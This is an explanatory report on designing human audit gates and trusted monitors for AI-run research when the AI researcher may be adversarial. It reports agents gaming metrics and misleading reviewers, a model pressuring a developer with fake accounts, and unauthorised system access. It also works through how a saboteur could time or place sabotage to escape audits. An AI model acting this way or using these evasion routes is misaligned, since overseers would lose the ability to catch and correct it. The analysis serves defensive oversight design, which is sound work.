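# Human decision gates in automated research when the AI researcher may be adversarial

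## Research checkpoints and the assumption of an adversarial researcher

In automated AI research, AI agents choose experiments, write and run the code, and report the results. An agent here is a language model that takes many actions in a row, using tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster, without a person prompting each one. The companies that build the most capable models already use such agents to help build the next ones. People are still responsible for the results, and they exercise that responsibility mostly at decision gates, which are points in a project where work stops until a person approves, changes or rejects it.

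How useful a human decision gate is depends on what the reviewer assumes about the automated researcher, an agent or team of agents that plans experiments, runs them and reports the results. The researcher may only make mistakes, in which case the gate works as quality control. Reviewers may also have to treat it as an adversarial researcher, one that pursues a hidden aim and chooses its actions to escape detection. That assumption makes almost every part of the review harder, including seemingly routine choices such as which steps to read.

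### From question to release

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. An overseer also cares about the moment when something leaves the project, whether that is a paper, a change to the company's code, or a training method that goes into the next model.

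Research has four natural gates for human decisions. At the plan gate, people decide whether the question is worth asking, what will count as success, and which data and computing power the researcher may use. At the launch gate, before an expensive run, they decide whether the design tests what it is supposed to test. At the results gate, they decide whether to believe the findings, and at the release gate, whether it is safe to act on them. Release approval is often the hardest to reverse, and it relies on everything people approved earlier.

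In a real pipeline, a person may end up making few of these decisions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a system they built in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Its agents do alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. In each run, the agents try to train a small open model out of one known fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

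People did the first part, choosing ten faults and the benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure them. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 test items and 25 model answers. They also wrote the rules, under which each agent's briefing lists the benchmarks but includes no test items. The briefing leaves out one further benchmark so that the researchers can check later whether an improvement carries over to a test the agents did not target.

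From there the agents take over, and four of them survey the literature. Then five automated researchers, all running Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a researcher reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, ranks some candidate methods, and writes up the best one as a "mini-paper" that sets out the motivation, data and training settings but no results. The system freezes this document before any score exists, which stops the researcher from rewriting the rationale to suit the outcome. A monitor then reads the code to check that the method uses no training data copied from the agent itself or any frontier model, no benchmark data, and no data generated by a larger model. Another monitor compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if they differ materially. Approval covers only that exact code, so any edit voids it. Training takes about half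 an hour on one chip, and a separate evaluator scores the result and disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities. The score goes on the leaderboard, and the next round begins.

In this loop, as Chen and colleagues describe it, no person approves anything. Monitors approve methods for training, and the monitor that reads the code is Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research. These checkpoints are separate from the human decision gates, which come before the run, when people settle the benchmarks and rules, and after it, when they decide what to do with the winning method.

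There are good reasons to leave the middle of the research to the agents. Across all runs they produced 1,601 methods, far more than anyone could check by rerunning them. An automated researcher cost roughly $4 an hour in computing, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which experienced researchers offered ideas. This comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The team detected no improvement when the agents started from a human idea.

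Chen and colleagues' main experiment used small models that matter little in themselves, but they also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought that version to 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Anyone who approved a result like this for production would be approving a change to how a leading model behaves.

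### How far automation has gone

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

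Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, has gathered the main figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher, and no part that Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. At OpenAI, as of November, the research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

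An agent "leads" here when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve what it produces. When it only "collaborates", it does large parts of the work under close direction, and people still make the decisions and combine the parts. Human researchers have therefore become reviewers in roughly 26% of the work.

The 26% figure is a rough estimate, and its second digit is not reliable. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. A rise from under 1% to about a quarter in six months would still be evident despite considerable measurement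 error, provided the errors did not themselves change much between February and August.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, studied the same company from inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible, and that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

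People also still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Examples from Pistillo and colleagues include starting a costly training run, scaling up an experiment, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. Senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees currently make these decisions. It is uncertain whether they will continue to, because waiting for human approval now visibly slows the work down. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input, and The Decoder, a trade publication, describes human code review as the company's new bottleneck.

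Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets, where oversight means both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and more decisions per day, and by leaving people with less of the hands-on familiarity that helps them notice problems. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and an employer can monitor them continuously in a way that human staff would not tolerate.

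### A project of 1,000 steps

An overseer first has to decide which models to rely on. An untrusted model is capable enough to do the research, but nobody can take its good intentions for granted. A trusted monitor is a model that people judge safe to rely on, often because it is weaker, and it reads the researcher's steps and scores how suspicious they are. But the models best able to follow sophisticated research are usually the ones people have least reason to trust. For example, the code monitor in Chen and colleagues' pipeline is Claude Opus 4.8, and if that model is untrusted as a researcher, it is also untrusted as a monitor.

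Suppose a company has a team of agents develop a training method that should make its next model more honest. The project produces 1,000 logged steps, each a unit of research work such as a code change, an experiment launch or a written result. It passes the plan, launch, results and release gates, with 250 steps before each. A trusted monitor reads every step and can flag any that may need human review. People have time to examine 50 steps closely over the whole project. This audit budget covers 5% of the work, a much larger share than at Anthropic and OpenAI, where people review well under 0.01% of what agents do.

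AI control is the practice of designing oversight to work even if the model is trying to defeat it. This doesn't require deciding whether the model has bad intentions, only analyzing what would happen if it did.

### Error, gaming and sabotage

A step in the thousand-step project can be bad for different reasons, and the step itself may not show which. Suppose the reviewer at the results gate sees a score that makes the honesty method look better than it is. The same score could come from an honest error, such as a bug that let some test questions into the training data. The researcher could also have gamed the metric, raising the score by some means other than the improvement it was supposed to measure. Or the researcher could have committed sabotage, inflating the score on purpose so that a dishonest model would pass for an honest one.

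Chen and colleagues scanned their agents' records after each run, had Claude Opus 4.8 read every suspicious one in full, and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent reran the same training, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the team included none of them in its reported methods.

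When an agent games a metric, the overseer knows it is trying to raise its score and can focus on the places that affect the score. The eight attempts to mislead a reviewer are closer to the adversarial case because the agent was working against the check itself, although its purpose was still to gain leaderboard points.

An overseer can't rely on past errors to decide where to look for sabotage, though they help a great deal in finding honest errors. Suppose the thousand-step project contains 20 honest errors, and reviewers know from experience that 15 of them will fall among the 100 steps that handle data. If the reviewers use all 50 audits on those 100 steps, they will examine 7.5 of the errors on average, compared with one if they choose 50 steps at random from the whole project.

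If the researcher sabotages one step in the same project and knows or guesses the reviewers' habits, it will place that step among the other 900, which the targeted audit never covers. The chance that anyone examines it then drops to zero. A random draw would have a 5% chance of selecting the step, which is low, but the researcher cannot reduce it without predicting the draw. Past errors help reviewers predict where accidental errors will occur, but an adversary can study which steps get checked and sabotage others.

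A clean audit is also weaker evidence when the researcher may be adversarial. Suppose competent reviewers check 50 randomly chosen steps out of 1,000 and find no flaws. Errors are probably not widespread in the other 950, but a saboteur may need only one planted flaw, and a sample of that size would miss it 95% of the time.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research directly from evaluating the process that produced it, and says that most real evaluation mixes the two. People rely mainly on the second kind when the output is hard to judge. They watch how an agent does on tasks they can grade and infer how it will do on tasks they can't. This inference is reasonable when the agent is merely fallible. But a scheming AI, Carlsmith's term for one that actively works against people in pursuit of power, can do well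 on the gradable tasks in order to earn trust on the others. Carlsmith concludes that scheming demands higher standards of evaluation, because the evaluation has to withstand a wider range of threats. A scheming AI can also withhold good research it could have done, which no inspection of submitted work would reveal.

### Is the assumption reasonable?

The best-known evidence for assuming an adversarial AI researcher comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer into approving it. The institute says that no harm resulted. When it later replayed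 the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often.

That developer was in much the same position as a reviewer at a gate, so the incident matters for gate design. The model's motive is less clear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The company attributed this incident and others like it to lax operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On that reading, Mythos 5 had no secret agenda and was pursuing an assigned goal with too few scruples about a person who stood in the way. The incident therefore shows that a current model will sometimes work against a human approver,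 but it doesn't show one pursuing a hidden aim of its own over the length of a project. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same tests, though the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether to credit improved training or the models' awareness that someone was evaluating them.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend, as low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if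 there were one. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Still, examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, that reassurance won't last long. A direct test of a model's intentions would help, but nobody has one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

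There is also a serious case that all this is too pessimistic for current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all their behaviour without anyone having noticed. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training these models actually received, and direct assessment of their behaviour. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, which would particularly weaken the evidence from direct assessment.

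After several Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. Misconduct that severe therefore appears very rare. However, an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents, and Claude itself read the 9.2 million transcripts that passed the first filter.

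Today's research agents don't look much like skilled adversaries. Chen and colleagues say their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection", and most of the cheating amounted to rerunning experiments in the hope of a luckier result. But a skilled adversary would leave much the same record, because only its clumsy attempts would show up in the log. Chen and colleagues don't treat their low count of cheating as reassurance about future agents, and warn that an agent more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring or select only its favourable runs.

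Both camps rate the present risk as low, but they disagree about how far anyone should rely on that. The trend favours caution. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned autonomous action "very low, but not fully negligible", and by the following August the company had raised its rating for misalignment to low. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but that they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. A company that waits for proof of bad intent before it redesigns its gates will have to do so while an adversarial AI is already working as its researcher.

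Treating the AI researcher as an adversary is therefore best understood as a design standard, which people can adopt without believing that the researcher is adversarial. It slows research because work spends more time waiting at gates. It also takes audits away from the steps where honest mistakes are most common. In the thousand-step project, each audit of a randomly chosen step leaves one fewer for the data-handling steps, where most of those mistakes are.

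## How to spend a limited budget of human audits

The plainest way to use the 50 audits in the thousand-step project is to draw 50 steps at random, so that every step has the same chance of review. Counting then gives the chance that the draw includes a bad step. Let N be the number of steps, m the number of audits and k the number of bad steps, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a. There are C(N, m) possible samples, and C(N−k, m) of them contain no bad step, so the chance of drawing at least one is

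1 − C(N−k, m) / C(N, m).

With a single bad step this comes to m/N, or 5%. It rises to about 40% with ten bad steps and to 93% with 50. To have a 90% chance of auditing at least one bad step, overseers need 205 audits if ten steps are bad and 900 if only one is. The chance of detecting a bad step is lower than these figures if reviewers sometimes fail to recognise one when they audit it.

Random sampling is suited to finding widespread faults. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question research staff about selected pieces of work to check whether anyone understands them. If staff would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5% of it, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance.

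As its automated research output grows, a company can keep track of general quality with a fairly constant number of audits, but the chance that those audits include a single act of sabotage shrinks in proportion. Suppose the agents produce 100,000 steps instead of 1,000, and the audit budget stays at 50. If 5% of the steps are bad, the audits still include at least one bad step about 92% of the time. If only one step is bad, the chance of auditing it falls from 5% to 0.05%.

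### Audits that the researcher can see

Auditing every twentieth step would also cover 5% of the project, but an adversarial researcher that noticed the pattern could misbehave only on the steps in between. Similarly, if audits covered only data-handling steps, it could misbehave on other steps.

Drawing the steps at random solves this only if the researcher can't tell when audits happen. Often it can, because an audit may halt the work, bring a question from the reviewer or leave a comment in the log. If the researcher also knows that there will be 50 audits, it can wait for the fiftieth and commit its sabotage in the remaining steps, of which there are about 19 on average. This plan fails only when step 1,000 is itself audited, which happens 5% of the time, and then the researcher does nothing. The plan succeeds in 95% of projects, the same rate as sabotaging a step picked blindly, but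 without any risk of detection.

### The inspection game

Arms control raised the same problem during the Cold War. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic tremors under a nuclear test ban, while the other side chooses when to cheat. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The most useful version here is in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), which allows for several violations.

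The game lasts n periods, and the inspector can inspect at most m times. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the violator simultaneously decides whether to violate. The violator sees every past inspection. The inspector detects a violation only by inspecting in the same period, and detection ends the game. The game is zero-sum. An undetected violation earns the violator a reward, and a detected one gives it a loss of b times that reward.

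A case with two periods, one inspection and one intended violation shows how the solution works. Let the reward and b both be 1, and let p be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. If the violator waits, it succeeds exactly when the inspection has already been used, so it gains p on average. If it acts at once, it gains 1 with probability 1−p and loses 1 with probability p, which averages 1−2p. The inspector minimizes the violator's better option by making the two equal, at p = 1/3. The violator then gains 1/3 on average whichever it chooses. If the inspector tossed a fair coin instead, the violator could gain 1/2 on average by waiting.

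Longer games yield to the same balancing, done backwards from the last period. Von Stengel's solution uses the sum

s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) b^(m−i), for i from 0 to m,

and the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

p = s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m).

With ten periods, two inspections and b = 1, s(10, 2) = 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 and s(9, 1) = 1 + 9 = 10, so the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 10/56, or about 18%. The inspector then reapplies the formula to the remaining periods and inspections. The probability of inspecting in the second period rises to 9/46, or about 20%, if there was no inspection in the first, and drops to 10% if there was.

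The value of a game is the average result when both sides play as well as they can. With one intended violation of reward 1, it is −36/56 for the inspector, so the violator expects to gain about 0.64. If the inspector instead picked two of the ten periods at random, a patient violator would expect to gain 0.80. The better plan saves slightly more of the inspections for later. For example, when one inspection remains, the last period should be 1+b times as likely to be inspected as any other.

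In the thousand-step project with b = 1, the formula gives a 4.99% chance of auditing the first step, almost the same as the 5% from a plain draw. Against a researcher that keeps count of the audits, the optimal plan lowers the researcher's expected gain from 0.95 to 0.90. Doubling the budget to 100 audits would lower the gain further, to 0.80. Good timing is worth having because it requires no extra audits, but it can't make up for a small budget.

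Keeping past audits secret helps overseers, but the benefit can be small. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) proves that a violator who sees past inspections does better than one who must plan without seeing them. The advantage is the difference between 0.64 and 0.60 in the ten-period example, and it almost disappears in the thousand-step project, provided the overseers follow the optimal plan and not the plain draw.

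### Not knowing what has already got through

An overseer halfway through a project doesn't know whether the unaudited steps contained sabotage. The best plan for the remaining audits might depend on this, because a researcher that has already succeeded in its sabotage may have nothing left to do, while one that is still waiting has to act soon.

In von Stengel's game, the inspection probability p does not depend on how many violations the violator intends or has already completed. With ten periods and two inspections, and each violation worth 1, a violator expects to gain 0.64 if it intends one violation, 1.14 if it intends two, and 2.14 if it intends eight. In every case, the inspector should inspect the first period with probability 10/56. Overseers can therefore run the plan knowing only how many steps and audits remain.

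The reason is intuitive when only one violation is intended. If it has already succeeded, nothing the inspector does later matters, so the inspector may as well act as though it were still to come. Dresher solved the game for one violation and for the maximum possible number, but never worked out the inspection probabilities. Von Stengel remarks that Dresher would probably have noticed that they are the same in both cases if he had. For the numbers in between, von Stengel gives no intuitive explanation beyond the algebra.

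Von Stengel proves that the result holds only if the violator's loss on detection is proportional to the reward it was trying for. This condition suits fines better than it suits AI models. If a company withdraws any model that it finds sabotaging research, the model loses as much for a small act as for a large one. The best plan would then depend on what the model had already achieved, which the overseers can't observe. They can still use von Stengel's plan as an approximation, but without the guarantee.

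### Announcing the plan

In the game so far, neither side announces its plan, and the violator sometimes violates while inspections remain. Von Stengel also studies an inspector who can publish its random plan and must then follow it. The inspection probabilities stay the same, but the violator now complies while any inspections remain. At those probabilities it gains nothing by violating now instead of waiting, and the slightest increase in inspection would make violating now the worse choice. This compliance benefits the inspector, for whom even a detected violation is worse than none.

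Once the inspections run out, the violator acts in every remaining period until it has done all it intended. With a fixed stock of audits, commitment therefore only postpones the sabotage. Von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number with an overall frequency and a public randomising device. In the thousand-step project, each step would have an independent 5% chance of an audit, so the AI would risk one whenever it acted. The drawback is an uneven workload. The total would average 50 but usually fall between 36 and 64, so the company would need some reviewers in reserve.

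Overseers can also wait until a decision gate to audit. Work has stopped by then and the log is complete, so they can sample 12 or 13 of the 250 finished steps when the researcher can no longer react. If each gate has its own audit allowance, the researcher can't wait for the whole budget to run out. But an audit at the gate comes too late if a step did its damage when it ran.

A 5% chance of audit deters sabotage at a single step only if the AI researcher's loss from detection is more than 19 times its gain from success. If success is worth 1 and detection is worth −b, the expected value of sabotage is 0.95 − 0.05b, which is negative only when b exceeds 19. If reviewers recognise only half of the sabotage they audit, b must exceed 39.

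Harsher penalties can make up for rare audits only if the audits keep happening, even though in the classical economic theory of deterrence only the product of the audit rate and the penalty matters. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models an AI problem-solver and its auditor as players in an inspection game. In that model, if nothing binds the auditor to keep checking, a larger penalty leads the auditor to check less often, and the solver behaves well no more often than before. In laboratory experiments that the paper cites, higher punishment did reduce inspection, although offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. Reviewers who find nothing month after month will have the same reason to check less.

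A commitment to audit also has to be believable. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that the advantage of moving first can vanish if the other side sees the first move with even slight noise. An automated researcher usually knows of the commitment only from a sentence in its instructions, which it cannot check. A long period without audits can also weaken deterrence. In the model of *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm that goes long enough without an audit concludes that the inspector probably lacks the capacity to carry one out, and greater willingness to audit need not restore deterrence. This is a reason to let the researcher see some audits. If audits happen at random at a constant rate, seeing one does not help the researcher predict when the next will come.

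### Does any of this apply to an AI model?

Von Stengel assumes that an inspection always catches a violation in progress, that one catch ends the game, and, in the version with commitment, that detection never benefits the violator. Any of these assumptions could fail for an AI researcher.

Avenhaus and Krieger analyze inspections that can miss violations. Suppose the violator would lose as much from detection as it would gain from success. If inspectors miss more than half of the violations they inspect, even a certain inspection won't deter the violator, and it is sure to act at some point. The best plan is then to give every remaining step the same chance of inspection. If the violator would lose more from detection than it would gain from success, inspectors can miss a larger share before a certain inspection stops being a deterrent.

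The company decides whether a researcher that has been caught once can continue. In Chen and colleagues' pipeline, the 39 methods that involved cheating were left out of the reported results, which is a mild consequence. If the same researcher stays on the project after a catch, it can try again, with a 95% chance of avoiding an audit each time. But a company can respond far more severely to an AI than to an employee. Thousands of agents may be copies of one model, so sabotage by one of them is a reason to stop them all and reopen their past work. A policy of doing this makes each audit more valuable, but it is expensive to carry out, and managers will be reluctant to trigger it over an ambiguous finding.

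Whether a model minds being detected is the hardest of the three to judge. An adversarial researcher avoids detection by definition, but only because detection would interfere with its aim. If it expects a newer model to replace it next month, it may have little to lose. Real models may not calculate this way. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), on the design of penalties for AI agents in online marketplaces, points out that a language model is sensitive to the wording of its prompt, so a rule tuned against a perfectly rational opponent may not change the model's behavior.

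Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that announcing weak enforcement can even reduce compliance. They had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants under an environmental rule that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others on the vendor list. Most models always complied when the prompt stated only the rule. When the researchers added that audits were random, a flag was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven of the twelve models and rose in none. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

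These assistants had no hidden aim and were trying to save their employer money. In nearly all the violations, their reasoning openly mentioned the rule. So the experiment doesn't show how a saboteur would respond to an announced audit rate. But it suggests that ordinary agents might cut corners more often if they learn that a human checks only one step in twenty. Overseers could announce that audits occur and that sabotage is forbidden, without disclosing the audit rate.

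There is better evidence about audits during training, where penalties directly change a model's behaviour. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small models against an imperfect automated grader, audited a random share of the answers with a more reliable one, and penalised answers whose scores were inflated. It varied the audit rate and the penalty together so that the expected penalty stayed the same. Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, which barely beat having no audits, although classical theory predicts equal deterrence. This is probably because a model in training learns from the penalties it receives, and rare audits produce few of them.

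*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reports on training runs in which models learned to fool a weak automatic checker. When audits only replaced false passes with the correct verdict, the cheating rate late in training was 46% with targeted audits and 42% with random ones. Adding a penalty to the targeted audits cut the rate to 0.04%. In coding tasks, auditing a tenth of the answers that passed the weak checker left cheating at 40% or more, while auditing a fifth brought it below 0.3%.

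These results apply to a company that trains its models on what the audits find. They are of little use for a researcher that already has a hidden aim and will finish its project before anyone retrains it. In that case it is safer to set b to zero and rely on detection alone. Von Stengel's formula then reduces to p = m/n, which is simple random sampling. Avenhaus and Krieger arrive at the same plan when inspectors miss too much.

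### Weighting audits by stakes

Plain sampling is as likely to audit a change to a chart label as a change to the safety evaluation, though a saboteur has more reason to target the evaluation. A uniform audit rate also deters unevenly. In the model of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), those with the least to lose are the last to be deterred as the rate rises, and auditing until all gaming stops is optimal only as the cost of audits approaches zero.

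Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out a better rule for settings such as benefit claims, where applicants may lie and an agency can check only some of them. The agency commits in advance to an audit probability for each type of claim. For the types it audits, the probability is essentially

(gain from a false claim − u) / penalty,

where u is the same for all of them. This leaves every such lie with the same expected profit, u, so a liar has no reason to prefer one to another. Claims that would bring in less than u get no audits. The agency lowers u as far as its budget allows.

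Suppose the overseers sort the thousand steps into three kinds and estimate how much harm sabotage could do in each. A cautious assumption is that the researcher's gain from successful sabotage equals that harm, and that detection only cancels the gain, so the penalty equals the gain. With 50 audits, u is about 2.1.

| Kind of step | Number of steps | Harm if sabotage succeeds | Audit chance, plain sampling | Audit chance, weighted by stakes |
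|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 1 | 5% | 0% |
| Significant | 90 | 4 | 5% | 47% |
| Critical | 10 | 10 | 5% | 79% |

Under plain sampling, a saboteur that picks a critical step does an expected harm of 9.5. Under the weighted plan, the most expected harm it can do is 2.1, with the same 50 audits. This improves on plain sampling far more than clever timing can, and it doesn't depend on the researcher caring whether it is caught. If the researcher faced a heavier penalty, say 20 units at any step, the rule would spread the audits more widely, at rates of 3% for routine steps, 18% for significant ones and 48% for critical ones.

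The weighted plan's weak point is its harm estimates. If overseers classify a step as routine when it can do serious damage, the plan leaves that step completely unprotected, and an adversarial researcher will look for such steps. The researcher might also divide the harm among many of them. People should therefore assign the categories themselves before the work begins, rather than accept the researcher's description of a step.

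Some audits should also go to a plain random draw. In the example, setting aside ten of the 50 for this raises the worst expected harm from 2.1 to about 2.5. Ten audits spread over a thousand steps will almost never catch a single act of sabotage, but they can show that the categories are badly wrong. By Bodkin and colleagues' figures, nine random audits are enough for a 90% chance of finding a problem that affects a quarter of the work. Bodkin and colleagues also want part of the audit budget to go to random or stratified selection, so that auditors can follow trends over time.

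Sharp boundaries between categories can also encourage evasion. In one version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues audited an answer whenever the main grader's score exceeded a second grader's by more than a fixed margin. They found a small excess of answers just below that margin, which they call a first sign that models learn to evade a rule they can anticipate. Tax economists see the same pattern in incomes that cluster just below the point where a higher rate begins. An audit probability that rises gradually with the stakes is harder for an AI researcher to game than a rule that starts at a fixed size of training run or number of changed lines.

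### Steps to audit every time

Under the weighted rule, a step's audit probability approaches 100% as the possible harm grows. If sabotage at the ten critical steps could do 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, each of those steps would have a 99.8% chance of being audited. Randomising their audits then serves no purpose. Auditing all ten takes a fifth of the budget, and the other 40 audits still cover 44% of the significant steps.

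Auditing a step every time also avoids most of the difficulties with commitment. The researcher doesn't have to believe an announced probability, and it gains nothing by counting past audits. If the step has to wait for approval, a reviewer who recognises the sabotage can stop it before it does any harm, whether or not the researcher cares about detection. The researcher will know which steps are always audited and look for others to sabotage, which is acceptable as long as sabotaging those can't do comparable damage.

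That last condition is hard to verify, so overseers will be tempted to keep adding steps to the list. If the list had 40 steps, only ten audits would remain for the other 960, and the chance that a reviewer would audit a sabotaged step among those would be about 1%.

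## How a trusted monitor selects steps for human review

If a trusted monitor first reads the log of all 1,000 steps in the project, people can audit the steps that look wrong instead of a random sample, and their odds of catching a harmful step may be far better than 5%. How much better depends on the series of handovers between the researcher's action and the person who judges it, because a harmful step can be missed at any of them.

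### From the log to the reviewer

Suppose the automated researcher edits the code that prepares the honesty test, and the edit drops the questions the new model does badly on. The system logs the edit as a step. The trusted monitor reads the step, perhaps together with the neighbouring ones, and scores how suspicious it is. If the score is above a threshold the overseers have set, the step is flagged. Flagged records can be long, so another model may summarise them. The flag waits in a queue until a person reads the summary, the record or both, and decides whether anything is wrong.

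AI companies do much of this selection after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which monitors read transcripts of whole sessions, each of which can contain many steps, and people judge what the monitors flag. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several layers of monitoring, including an automatic check of coding sessions, a separate check of proposed changes to shared code, and whatever staff notice in ordinary use.

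People detect a harmful step only if every link in the chain holds, so the detection probability is a product:

detection probability = c × f × r × h

Here c is the share of activity that the monitor covers, f is the chance that it flags a harmful step it covers, r is the chance that a person reviews the flag, and h is the chance that the reviewer recognises the harm. With c = 95%, f = 80%, r = 93% and h = 70%, the product is 49%, so the overseers miss about half of the harmful steps even though no single value looks bad.

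The review also has to finish before the damage is done. If only half of the successful reviews do, review prevents about a quarter of the harm.

Average rates can make the chain look stronger than it is against an adversary. Suppose half of harmful steps are blatant and half are subtle. The monitor flags all the blatant steps and 60% of the subtle ones, and reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged blatant steps and 30% of the flagged subtle ones. The average rates are 80% for flagging and 60% for recognition, which multiply to 48%. But an adversarial researcher would choose subtle steps, and reviewers would recognise only 18% of those (60% × 30%), even if the monitor covered every step and reviewers checked every flag.

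### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose 5 of the project's 1,000 steps are harmful, and the monitor flags 80% of harmful steps and 5% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 4 harmful steps and about 50 harmless ones. If people audit 50 of these 54 flagged steps at random, they will see about 3.7 harmful steps on average, compared with 0.25 if they audit 50 steps at random from the whole project.

Now suppose the agents produce 100,000 steps, of which 5 are still harmful. The monitor again flags 4 of them, along with about 5,000 harmless steps. Fifty audits cover 1% of the flags, so people review about 0.04 harmful steps on average, and there is a 96% chance that they review none. The monitor is as accurate as before, but harmful steps have fallen from one in 200 to one in 20,000, and false alarms have increased with the number of harmless steps.

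Drawing audits from the flagged steps instead of from all steps improves the odds by at most a factor of f divided by the false-alarm probability, which is 16 here. When flags far outnumber audits, halving the false alarms therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of audits. Raising f from 80% to 100% would improve the odds by only a quarter.

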